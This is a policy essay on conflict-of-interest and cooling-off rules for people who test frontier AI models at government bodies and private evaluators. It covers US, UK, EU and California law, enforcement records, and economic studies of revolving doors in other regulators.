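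Whitford (2026) reported in August, in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, that state lawmakers are also interested in auditors. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California wants mandatory audits while its lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. It is unclear whether the audit requirement under discussion would limit auditors' job moves.

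A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and left the rules on auditors' independence to a state agency, but the governor vetoed it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit or restrict the evaluators' other jobs.

### Proposals from researchers and AI institutes

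Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits, after leaving his job as OpenAI's policy chief, as Kahn (2026) reported at its launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. In January 2026 the institute led *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny in several respects than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. This argument supports having audits but does not settle how long an auditor should wait before joining a company she has audited.

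AVERI wants auditors to examine whole companies instead of individual models, as Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (2026). This would make the accounting rules easier to copy, because an audit of a company can cover a fixed period, as a financial audit does. A tester who left company A in June 2026 would stay out of A's 2026 audit but could work on the 2027 one, and nobody would have to establish when A began developing a particular model. She might still have to judge a safety system she had built if A kept using it.

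Governments have worked together on how to test AI models, but not on who should test them. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, issued guidance for third-party evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers choosing, running and debugging automated tests, but contains nothing on staff moves, recusal or conflicts of interest.

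The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still offers useful technical advice here. It tells evaluators to keep full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, and to record and explain every change they make to a test. With those records, a colleague could carry out the kind of review that auditing requires after an auditor discusses a job with a client. The colleague could check, for instance, whether the lead evaluator had stopped improving the prompts just before A's model reached a worrying score.

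The guidance also recommends keeping test questions or answers private, because a model that has seen them in training may score higher than it should. A tester who moves to a developer still remembers them. An evaluator could replace the questions she knew best, which would protect the next test without restricting her.

### The case against copying these models

The main objection to cooling-off rules for AI testers is that testers are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, reports that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says its author knew of nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience.

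This shortage is a stronger argument against section 206 than against the other rules, because one person's move disqualifies everyone she worked with. A large accounting firm that loses a client has thousands of others, and the client can choose among several firms. But if each of the five accord signatories best known for building frontier models hired one METR lead evaluator a year for a senior safety post, METR could not assess any of them under such a rule.

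The rule for bank examiners is tolerable partly because an examiner who can't join one bank can still apply to more than 4,000 others in the US. There are far fewer AI developers, so a tester barred from joining one has perhaps four comparable employers left. If the ban also covered that developer's competitors, she would have none, and the rule would deter testers in the same way as the industry-wide ban that Uuk proposed for the Commission's experts.

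**Short test cycles.** Accounting and banking rules assume yearly inspections. METR published at least three assessments of Anthropic in 2026, and a one-year exclusion could have kept it from doing any of them. By the time a barred tester could join the developer, the models she had tested would probably be outdated, and her skills might be too.

The last objection is partly about how to measure the waiting period. If the rule followed auditing and required one full cycle without her, the wait under the House draft would be about six months. A limit on using secrets could end even sooner, when the developer released the model. But a limit on contacting her former colleagues should still run for a fixed period, because her influence over them doesn't fade faster when developers release models more often.

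The shortage of testers is a weaker argument against the narrower rules. The bank rule would restrict only the lead evaluator, at one company, for a limited time. Removing someone who is negotiating a job is harder on a small team, but any competent colleague with access to the records can review that person's work afterwards. Evaluators could adopt this recusal rule now, provided the developer agreed in advance to give the replacement the same access as the person removed.

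A private evaluator would find it harder to ban her from joining A. California, where METR is based, voids most agreements that stop employees from taking another job, so the restriction would have to come from legislation or from a promise by A not to hire her.

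## How the rules are enforced

A tester who joins a developer might lobby her former colleagues or use what she knows about a rival's unreleased model. The rules are much easier to enforce against lobbying, because the colleagues she contacts will notice it, though authorities rarely punish even that. Usually only her new employer could notice her using a rival's secrets, and it would benefit from them.

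### US crimes that rarely reach court

A CAISI tester who is unsure what she may do can ask an agency ethics official for written advice, before or after she leaves. Suppose the official writes that she may join developer A but may not argue with CAISI about her test of A's model. If she follows this advice in good faith, she could still be prosecuted, but under federal ethics regulations the Justice Department may take her reliance on it into account. The department rules out prosecution only if she followed a formal advisory opinion from the Office of Government Ethics. If she ignores the official's letter, it becomes evidence that she knew about the ban.

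Work after government was among the four subjects that employees asked about most in 2025, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*. Most of the officials who run agency ethics programmes have other duties, and 76% of them spent less than a quarter of their time on ethics. Dylus-Yukins and Payne analysed the same data for the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, and found a drop of 274 full-time ethics officials (*The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, 2026). The number at the White House fell from 18 to four, which matters for the CAISI officials whom the administration reportedly planned to move there.

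While a tester works for the government, a financial disclosure form may reveal her shares in a developer, or a colleague may point out that she is testing a former employer's model. After she leaves, the agency mostly depends on her former colleagues to report an improper call. They can go to the ethics office or to the inspector general, the department's internal investigator.

Outsiders can also file complaints. In January the Campaign Legal Center (2026) asked the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general. It alleged that Blanche had issued a prosecution policy that helped the digital asset industry while he had a financial interest in the matter. The group relied on news reports and public financial disclosures. It would struggle to build a similar complaint about a typical tester, because junior staff file confidential disclosure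 forms, if they file any.

An agency can discipline a current employee itself, but it must refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. Agencies took 1,098 disciplinary actions in 2025 for breaches of the standards of conduct, and nearly half involved misuse of position. Only 58 involved the impartiality rules, which cover former employers, and three involved the rules on seeking a job. Senior officials alone filed 3,568 notices of job negotiations that year. The low number of disciplinary actions under these rules could mean that almost everyone recuses themselves properly, or that agencies rarely catch those who don't.

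Agencies also referred 141 possible violations of the conflict-of-interest statutes to the Justice Department. Prosecutors accepted eight, declined 121 and had not decided on the other 12 by the end of the year. Only two of the referrals involved section 207, which restricts work after leaving government. An agency can't discipline someone for breaking that statute, because the person has already left.

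Leaving the agency can also end a disciplinary case about earlier conduct. In 28 of the referred cases, the employee left before the agency decided whether to act. A tester who assessed a developer's model while negotiating a job there could therefore escape discipline by taking the job, and only the Justice Department could then act against her.

The referral figures alone don't show that the department is losing interest in these cases, though Dylus-Yukins and Payne see them as a sign of it. The Treasury made 81 of the referrals, and the other 60 are close to the yearly average of 56 under Biden. The analysis also doesn't give the share that prosecutors declined in earlier years. A better reason to expect few prosecutions is the report by Wiggins (2026), in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers*, that white-collar prosecutions had fallen to their lowest level in at least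 four decades.

Agencies are also permitting more conflicts of interest through waivers. They issued 249 individual waivers of the financial-interest statute in 2025, about twice the yearly average for 2021 to 2024.

The penalties are severe on paper. Under 18 U.S.C. 216 (reproduced in Justia's *Penalties and injunctions*, 2021), violating the statute on financial interests or the one on later work can bring up to a year in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term rises to five years if the violation is willful. The Attorney General can also bring a civil case, where the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the civil penalty can reach $50,000 per violation or the amount the person received or was offered for the conduct, whichever is larger. A court can also order the person to stop.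 That might be the most useful remedy for AI testing, since it could end the lobbying while CAISI is still writing its findings.

Few people have faced these penalties for what they did after leaving government. In an index of past cases, the U.S. Office of Government Ethics lists seven under the one-year ban for senior staff, the latest from its 2013 survey of prosecutions. It lists six under the two-year ban for supervisors, the latest from 2011. In 2022, Richard Olson, a former ambassador to Pakistan, pleaded guilty to breaking the ban on helping foreign governments. He had helped Qatar influence US officials within a year of leaving government, and he received probation and a fine.

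### British contracts and publicity

The business appointment rules bind civil servants because departments must include them in employment contracts, as the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's management of the Business Appointment Rules* (2017) explains. A department could therefore sue a former AISI tester for breach of contract. The Cabinet Office instead relied on departments, publicity and the threat to a person's reputation. Publicity does little to deter junior testers, because departments don't publish decisions about them.

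The auditors examined eight departments and found that none could be sure its former staff were obeying the rules. None looked for breaches, and only one had a policy for dealing with them. Another saw no realistic prospect of enforcing the rules once someone's employment contract had ended. Over five years, seven of the departments attached conditions to at least 187 approvals but sent only six notices to new employers, and a developer can't hold a new employee to a condition it doesn't know about.

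Outsiders also couldn't tell how many people had skipped the process. In 2015-16, 261 deputy directors and directors left the civil service, and departments published decisions on 67 of them, though the rest may not have needed to apply. Of the 170 decisions published by June 2017, only five included a waiting period.

In April 2017 the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee criticised the UK's rules on jobs that ministers and top officials take after leaving office. It called the system ineffectual and objected to relying on the press to expose breaches. In 2025 Eric Pickles, a former chair of the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised on those jobs, told MPs that the body was "dead in the water, next to useless".

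DSIT did not exist in 2017, and departments may have improved since then. The Civil Service Commission published its first audit of how departments handle applications from staff in lower grades on 17 September 2026, and its review of the rules for senior staff on 17 November. The audit covered departments' procedures, not what people did in their new jobs.

The October 2025 reform added one financial sanction, which applies only to ministers. After a serious breach, the government can ask a former minister to repay any severance payment, according to Markson's *Revolving-doors shakeup* (2025). The Cabinet Office's current rules specify no penalty for civil servants.

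The government asked the commission to be more flexible about late applications. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, argued that refusing them all lets people who have broken the rules work without conditions. The commission can now advise on conditions if applicants admit the mistake and agree to follow the process. This could help with a tester who didn't know she had to apply, but it also makes it less risky to start the job first and apply later.

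If DSIT sued to keep a former tester out of a job, she could argue that the condition it had placed on her future work was an unlawful restraint of trade. English courts refuse to enforce such a contract term unless it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Protecting a developer's secrets should count as a legitimate interest, but avoiding embarrassment to the department might not.

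A two-year wait would face the same objection as a two-year EU ban if the models she tested came out within months. A wait that ended when they were released would be easier to defend, especially if DSIT paid her during it. A lobbying ban is safer still because it lets her take the job.

British courts can be tougher on a person who profits from official secrets. George Blake, a former intelligence officer and Soviet spy, published a memoir that broke his promise of secrecy, and in 2000 the House of Lords let the government take the royalties he was still owed. The judges treated the remedy as exceptional. A published memoir is also far easier to detect than an engineer's use of remembered information.

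### EU discipline and the Farkas case

The EU's Staff Regulations allow the Commission to discipline former officials as well as current ones. Its investigators can open a case after a complaint, a press report or a tip from a colleague. The appointing authority decides on the penalty, which the person can challenge in the EU courts. If the person draws an EU pension, the authority can withhold part of it for a time. A contract agent who leaves the AI Office at 35 would not yet be drawing one, so the penalty might be no more than a reprimand.

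The Commission has more power before a staff member starts a new job, because it can forbid the move, but it rarely does. For *How the European Commission manages 'revolving doors' moves of its staff members* (2022), the European Ombudsman examined 100 of the Commission's decisions from 2019 to 2021 and found that it had prohibited only two activities. The sample included staff who wanted outside work during unpaid leave as well as staff who were leaving. Many of those jobs may have been harmless, so the low number of prohibitions doesn't prove that the Commission was careless. The Ombudsman also found significant improvements since an earlier inquiry.

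The Ombudsman's stronger criticism concerned the conditions that the Commission places on former staff's new jobs instead of banning them. Daniel Freund (2022), a member of the European Parliament who wants an independent EU ethics body, quotes the Ombudsman's advice that the Commission forbid a lobbying job "if restrictions cannot be effectively monitored or enforced". For AI testing staff, that advice would favour a condition against calling the AI Office over one against using secrets from a new employer's rival, because calls are probably easier to detect. If the Commission thought the secrets were the main danger, it might have to forbid the job for a while.

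The best-known case involves Adam Farkas, who was executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules for EU banks. In 2019 the EBA let him leave, subject to conditions, to run the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks. Change Finance, a coalition of civil society groups, complained to the European Ombudsman, who concluded that the EBA should not have allowed the move, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman launches inquiry into revolving doors in EU institution*.

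The Ombudsman can't overturn such a decision, and Farkas kept the job. But the EBA accepted the recommendations and, according to EU Reporter, now cuts off staff's access to confidential information as soon as it knows they are moving to another job. The Commission also imposed a two-year cooling-off period on meetings between its staff and AFME's chief executive.

Both changes would suit a testing body. If a tester reports a job offer from A, an administrator can close her access to B's files the same day, before she learns anything more. A limit on meetings applies to the staff who stay, whom the testing body can still discipline. CAISI or AISI could tell its testers not to discuss an open evaluation with a former colleague who has joined the developer, and this would work even if the former colleague broke every promise she had made.

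### Recusal at a private evaluator

A private evaluator such as METR can take someone off a test without a special law. It decides who works on each assessment, so it can reassign a tester with a conflict and discipline one who hid it. Detecting conflicts is harder, because METR depends on the tester to mention that a recruiter has written to her, while the developer knows about the talks from the start.

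The agreement that gives an evaluator access to a model could require the developer to tell the evaluator about job talks with anyone testing that model. Testers may not want their employer to know they are looking for work, so the developer could warn the tester first and let her end the talks or report them herself. She could still take the job, but she would have to leave the assessment.

### California's ban on non-compete contracts

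METR can't easily stop a tester from joining a developer after she resigns, because it is based in Berkeley, and section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so an ordinary employer can't use them.

The leading case, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), involved a tax manager at an auditing firm. The firm's contract let employees take jobs with clients, but for 18 months after leaving, they could not provide the same kind of professional services to clients they had recently served. The California Supreme Court held that even this restriction was void and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. A contract that stopped a METR tester from joining developer A at all would be more restrictive than Andersen's.

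METR also shouldn't include a non-compete clause just to signal disapproval of these moves. Since 2024, California has banned employers from putting void non-compete clauses in employment contracts, and employees can sue over them. The state claims its ban applies wherever the contract was signed, so an evaluator in another state could face a dispute if one of its testers moved to a developer in San Francisco.

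Apollo Research was founded in London, and English law gives employers more power to restrict where former staff work. A contract could bar a tester for a few months from joining a developer she had assessed, if the evaluator could show a court that it needed the time to protect confidential information. Two evaluators doing the same work could therefore have quite different powers over staff who leave.

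### Promises not to hire

A developer could promise an evaluator not to hire the evaluator's testers. A tester would then lose a possible job without having signed anything, and competition law protects workers from many such agreements. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's staff. The companies settled, and four of them later paid employees $415 million. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for agreeing not to poach each other's employees.

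Courts are more likely to accept a limit on hiring when it is a reasonable part of a genuine joint project. In *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted one staffing company's promise not to solicit the employees of another staffing company it worked with to supply nurses to hospitals. Courts might accept an agreement between METR and a developer on similar grounds, since its purpose would be to make the assessment trustworthy.

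A clause barring an AI developer from hiring its evaluator's staff would have to be narrow, so it should cover only the testers who assessed that developer. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a client's promise not to hire anyone from a computer consultancy for a year. The client had hired someone who had never worked on its project. The judges left open whether a narrower clause, covering only people who had done work for the client, would be enforceable.

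An evaluator also has a selfish reason to want a no-hire clause, because developers can offer its staff shares and it can't. A court might suspect that the clause's real aim was to keep testers from leaving for better pay. A short restriction that covered only people who can influence the findings would make that suspicion less plausible.

A joint promise by several developers would be riskier. If five developers agreed not to hire anyone from METR, testers would lose most of the market for their skills, and the arrangement would look much like the one from 2010. A policy that one developer adopted on its own would raise fewer problems.

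### Secrets, paid notice and conditions on the developer

California bans non-compete contracts, but a developer can still sue a tester for misusing its trade secrets, and an evaluator can still enforce a valid confidentiality agreement. However, California courts won't keep a tester out of a job merely because she knows something useful to her new employer. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), an appeals court rejected the theory of inevitable disclosure, which lets a judge block a move because the person could not avoid using what she knows. To block a move, a developer would need evidence that the tester had misused its secrets or was threatening to.

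Copying files leaves that kind of evidence, but remembering an attack doesn't, and A's engineers may think it was her own idea. Evaluators can do more about this beforehand, by using internal silos like METR's and recording who opened which files. The records would also protect an innocent tester whose new employer happened to make the same discovery as B.

Paid notice periods allow a leaver's confidential knowledge to go out of date before she starts a new job. If her contract allows it, a British employer can put her on "garden leave", keeping her on the payroll but away from work. A London testing organisation could use three months of leave to keep her from joining a developer until an unreleased model came out. An English court might enforce the leave if its length was reasonable.

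In California most employees can resign at any time, so a long compulsory notice period would be much harder to enforce. METR could still invite a tester to stay for a few months on full pay and do work that involved no developer's secrets, but she could refuse. If she joined a developer, METR would take a legal risk by taking back money she had already earned, because in 1965 the state's supreme court struck down a contract that cancelled a retired employee's pension for working for a competitor.

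A developer can accept limits on how it uses a new recruit without limiting whom it hires. Developer A could agree not to let a former METR tester work on its response to her assessment, and to send someone else to meetings with METR. If she joined a call, METR would notice the breach and could end the meeting. A could also promise not to assign her to work where B's secrets would be useful. METR could not easily check this, so A would need to keep an internal record that an outside auditor could inspect.

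Developers could also publish how many people they hired from bodies that had tested their models in the past year, and how long each person had waited before joining. Because there are so few testers, these figures might identify someone even without names, so a developer would need to tell recruits about the disclosure before they accepted a job. Readers could then see whether a favourable assessment came before a job offer, but they would still have to judge whether the two were connected.

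## Evidence on what cooling-off periods change, and what they cost

A job offer that follows a favourable assessment may be a coincidence, a reward or a sign that the developer recognised good work. Economists have tried to distinguish between these explanations in other professions, using records of who made each decision and where that person worked next. Their studies suggest that some people are more lenient towards a future employer, usually by a modest amount. Cooling-off periods seem to change some decisions, but they also deter people from the job. None of the studies below covers AI testers, so their relevance depends on how closely each job resembles AI testing.

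### Patent examiners

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million decisions to the examiners who made them, then used lists of licensed patent practitioners to identify the firms those examiners joined. The office allocates applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a firm they like.

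Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. The lower figure, equal to about 8.5 percentage points on an average grant rate of 63%, comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how lenient each examiner and how successful each firm generally is. Other inventors later cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

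An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann works, cautions that these data alone can't show that examiners were hoping for a job. A firm might hire an examiner because it had enjoyed dealing with her. But Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that never hired the examiner, and so can't have been rewarding her. She was about five percentage points more likely to grant their applications if they were in the same ZIP code as the firm she eventually joined. The bias towards future employers was also larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and smaller in recessions.

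If AI testers behave in the same way, a tester who wants to leave may go easy on several developers, including some that never make her an offer. A recusal that starts when job talks start would come too late to prevent this.

However, patent examiners have unusual freedom. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp, because supervisors are busy and want their teams to finish more cases. An AI evaluation that several people run and review leaves less room for one person's leniency.

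### Credit-rating analysts

Credit analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and some later work for companies they rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, which is modest.

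This method could work in AI testing when two bodies assess the same model. If a METR tester later joined the developer, a researcher could check whether METR's findings had been milder than AISI's. The comparison would be less precise than it is for credit ratings, because the two bodies may run different tests with different levels of access.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) explains that theory doesn't settle whether ratings get worse when analysts move to banks. Analysts have a reason to be lenient if banks hire them in return for favours, but a reason to be accurate if banks hire them for their skill. The former congressman Barney Frank, by contrast, thought the problem was obvious. He said that criticising a company while hoping that it will hire you "goes against what we know about human nature".

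Kempf found that analysts at the rating agency Moody's who later joined investment banks were more accurate, on average, than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time. But they lost this advantage on the small share of securities that their future employers had underwritten. According to ProMarket, their performance on those securities got worse in their last year at Moody's.

Kempf's results favour narrow rules over broad ones. Under a ban on joining any bank, Moody's might have lost some of its most accurate analysts. A review of each departing analyst's final year of work on the bank that hired them would have addressed most of the problem. The auditing standard on job talks already requires this kind of review.

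### Lawyers who get hired for being tough

The hope of a private job can also make an official stricter. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. It measured strictness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

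In cases that involved damages, the lawyers who left for law firms won more than the others did. The two groups did not differ overall on the other two measures. The lawyers who joined firms specialising in defence against the SEC had been the toughest. A lawyer whose new firm ranked at the 75th percentile for such work had won 28% more in damages, and had been about 7% more likely to charge the chief executive, than one whose new firm did a typical amount of it.

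Some lawyers who joined specialist firms were exceptions. Their enforcement had been weaker on some measures if they were based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firms already employed many former SEC staff. deHaan and colleagues also had no data on investigations that the SEC dropped without bringing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

Evidence from bank supervision offers some support for the more optimistic view. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites research showing that more people move between bank regulators and the private sector when enforcement is intense. This may be because regulators learn more at such times, which makes them more valuable to employers.

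However, strict enforcement brings law firms clients, which gives them a reason to favour tough SEC lawyers. An AI developer may have no such reason to favour tough testers. The law firm was not the defendant, whereas a developer that hires someone who tested its product may be hiring someone who criticised it.

Some AI testing still resembles the SEC lawyers' position. A tester who breaks a developer's safeguards demonstrates a skill that the developer's security team wants, so hoping for a job there should make her try harder. She has much less chance to demonstrate skill when she decides whether an ambiguous result is worrying enough to report, and reporting it could delay a release. If the hope of a job distorts AI testing, I expect it to affect testers' conclusions more than their attacks.

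### Do restrictions change decisions?

Evidence that job prospects influence people doesn't prove that a cooling-off period removes the influence. The clearest evidence on the rules themselves comes from local government finance. When an American town borrows money by issuing bonds, it often negotiates the terms with an investment bank, called the underwriter, which buys and resells the bonds. The underwriter then profits from trading them, and complicated terms give it an advantage over other traders.

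Some states make officials wait before they take a job at a firm connected to their work. Brancaccio and Kang (2025), in *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market*, used differences in these laws between states and over time to study bonds that local governments issued from 2010 to 2013. Adopting such a law reduced the number of nonstandard terms by 6% on average. Officials negotiated these bonds while still in their posts, so the laws affected their work in government as well as their later careers.

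The bonds did not necessarily get better, though, because Brancaccio and Kang found that nonstandard terms also gave local governments flexibility in repaying their debts and made default less likely. If AI evaluators became harsher after a cooling-off rule came in, it would be similarly unclear whether their findings were more accurate or they were trying to look independent.

Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, found much less. They studied American electricity prices, which state commissioners regulate, from 1960 to 1996. After a state restricted the jobs officials could take after leaving, industrial prices rose more slowly for about three years and then returned to their earlier trend. Household and commercial prices did not change. Law and Long think commissioners eventually had to let companies pass on higher costs. AI testers face no similar pressure, so this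 result is weak evidence of how a cooling-off rule would affect their findings.

A change at the SEC gives more direct evidence about the American one-year ban for senior staff. SEC employees were exempt until April 2014. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 609 enforcement lawyers whose pay was within $5,000 of the threshold at which the ban applies. After the exemption ended, lawyers just above the threshold brought more enforcement actions than those just below it, including more contested cases and more cases alleging fraud. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the prospect of a private job had been making lawyers lenient.

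This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that the toughest SEC lawyers went to specialist defence firms. The ban may also have sorted lawyers into groups above and below the threshold without changing anyone's behaviour. The share of these lawyers below the threshold rose from 64% before the change to 94% after it, and the few left above it may have been those who never planned to leave and were keenest on enforcement.

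### Staying just below the pay threshold

The same crowding appeared well beyond the SEC. Kalmenovitz and colleagues collected nearly 22 million annual pay records of federal employees from 2004 to 2021. In 33 of the 166 agencies they could analyse, an unusual number of people earned just under the threshold at which the law would have counted them as "senior". About half of the employees who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold stayed under it. Those who gave up the most pay to do so lost an average of $6,388 a year.

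Several checks suggest that people did this on purpose. At the SEC, the cluster appeared only after the exemption ended. When the researchers tested a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clusters in just two agencies. Employees approaching the real threshold got fewer promotions and smaller raises, although they had done better than their colleagues earlier in their careers. Those just under it were also more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists.

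Congressional staff responded in the same way to a 2007 law that barred anyone who earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employer for a year. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that staff kept their pay below that level. According to PoliSciData, those staff were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists, and they brought in more revenue at the start of their lobbying careers.

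Most testers at CAISI earn too little for the ban to apply, so the problem is more likely to affect the people the agency needs for its top posts. With the threshold at $197,220, a scientist who accepts a salary of $197,000 instead of $198,000 loses $1,000 a year and avoids the ban. A good tester might also turn down a promotion to avoid it, which would hurt an agency that already has trouble filling leadership posts.

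A cooling-off rule for AI testers would be harder to avoid if it depended on their work rather than their pay, for example by covering anyone who had tested an unreleased model in the past year. Most people who want to test models would not give that up to escape a later restriction. A rule that covered only the "lead" tester would be easier to avoid, because a team could give the title to someone with no plans to leave.

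### Who stays away

The best evidence on recruitment comes from American state legislatures. Forty states now restrict lobbying by former officials, usually for a fixed time after they leave. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared states that had adopted these laws with states that adopted them later or never.

The cooling-off laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office from 6.1% to about 2.2%. But the number of new candidates also fell by about 15%, and sitting legislators became more likely to run again. The chance that a candidate would face no opponent rose by 9.4 percentage points, from 31%.

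Only about 12% of legislators ever became lobbyists, so the laws deterred people from politics by restricting a career that most of them would never have had. A job at a developer is probably a more common next step for an AI tester, which suggests that a strict ban could deter a larger share of applicants. But a private evaluator can offer higher pay to make up for the restriction, while prospective political candidates can't negotiate the salary of the office.

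The laws also changed who ran. Moderates and independents dropped out more than candidates with strong political views. Fisman and colleagues explain this with a model in which people with strong convictions care less about later earnings. Their results on candidates' education were mixed.

The same thing could happen at a testing body. If a ban on later jobs at developers puts off people who simply like the technical work, a larger share of the remaining applicants will have strong views on the dangers of AI. Curi reports that critics already object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has devoted much effort to AI risk. A rule meant to make evaluators look independent of developers could therefore make them look more partisan.

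Evidence from other public offices is less consistent. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise and served shorter terms than those in other states. State legislators, by contrast, stayed longer. Fisman and colleagues also cite a study of local politicians in Italy, where restrictions on later jobs raised politicians' average level of education. Fisman and colleagues suggest that jobs in Italy's state-owned companies had mainly attracted politicians with few other options. AI testers with experience at a frontier developer have many other options, so the Italian result probably doesn't apply to them.

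### The size of the trade-off

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their pay data to build a model of how federal employees would respond to different rules. The table compares three changes with the current one-year ban. "Leniency" means how much employees go easy on companies to improve their job prospects, and "labour supply" means how many people are willing to work for the government.

| Change | Effect on leniency | Effect on labour supply |
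|---|---|---|
| A two-year ban | Falls by 0.5% | Falls by 0.13% |
| No ban | Rises by 1.7% | Rises by 0.18% |
| Leniency becomes twice as costly to the employee, for example through closer monitoring | Falls by 50.2% | Falls by 4.1% |

A longer ban has little effect in the model because employees can avoid it by staying below the pay threshold, which doesn't exempt them from monitoring. Monitoring drives away more people, but it removes about three times as much leniency per person lost as a longer ban does. These results come from a model rather than from real policy changes, and they depend on an assumption about how strongly lifetime pay affects people's choice of job. Still, they support paying a second person to check the transcripts before lengthening a cooling-off period.

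The effect of a ban on labour supply would probably be larger in AI testing. In the simplest version of the model, the share of pay that an employee will give up to avoid the ban is:

λ × θ × τ ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is how attractive the outside job is compared with the government one, and τ is the share of outside earnings that the ban takes away. The employee discounts future income at rate r, and her pay grows by μ a year.

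The $6,388 that federal employees gave up was about 3.5% of the threshold salary. If a tester gets outside offers twice as often as they did and finds the outside job three times as attractive, the ban matters six times as much to her, and she would give up about a fifth of her pay to avoid it. A testing body would have to pay her roughly that much extra to accept the ban. Both multiples are guesses, but neither seems extreme for someone several frontier developers would like to hire.

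A rule that kept a tester out of the job altogether, instead of only limiting her contacts with the government, would cost her more.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that regulators may accept lower salaries because they expect well-paid private work afterwards, so closing off that work would make them more expensive to hire. De Chiara and Schwarz argue for a conditional restriction, which would leave skilled regulators some good career options. For AI testers, the condition could be whether they had assessed the company that wants to hire them.

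### Limits on arriving and limits on leaving

A cooling-off period for new hires shrinks the pool of testers immediately. Suppose eight people apply to run cybersecurity evaluations, and five of them left a developer in the past year. If the testing body requires a one-year gap, it has three candidates. If it instead restricts which jobs testers can take after they leave, all eight can start right away, though one or two may withdraw because of the restriction.

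The other five could apply again when their year is up, but few people can go a year without work, and some of the five would take a job at another developer. An entry limit may therefore keep people out for much longer than its stated length.

The evidence for excluding people because of past jobs is also weaker. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in how tough SEC lawyers were if they had come from private law firms. This part of the study covered only 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case, so it could have missed a modest bias. It also examined industry background in general, and did not test whether lawyers favoured a former employer or its clients.

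The result fits a rule that lets former developer staff become testers but recuses them from their old company's models. The case for an entry limit may be stronger for leaders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research arguing that moves by SEC division heads may expose the regulator to cultural bias. A director with an industry outlook can influence every evaluation, and recusal from one company's models doesn't address that.

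### What is different about AI testing

Private jobs probably attract AI testers more strongly than they attracted the people in these studies. After two years, a patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a newly hired patent attorney can earn up to $160,000. CAISI pays at most just under $200,000 on the ordinary federal scale, and neither CAISI nor METR can match the shares that AI developers offer.

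There are also very few frontier developers, so a tester who annoys two or three of them may lose half of her best options. Patent examiners could apply to many law firms, so annoying one did little harm to their careers. A tester also deals with the same companies repeatedly, which gives them time to form an opinion of her. Testers can also work for other kinds of evaluator, which reduces this pressure somewhat. Curi notes that many companies, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients.

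However, outsiders can repeat some AI tests once a model is public. If a tester reports that a model can't help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and a student shows a month after release that it can, the tester's reputation suffers, including among developers that want to hire competent staff. This should make lenient testing riskier for testers than lenient patent examination is for examiners, since a weak patent may go unchallenged for years.

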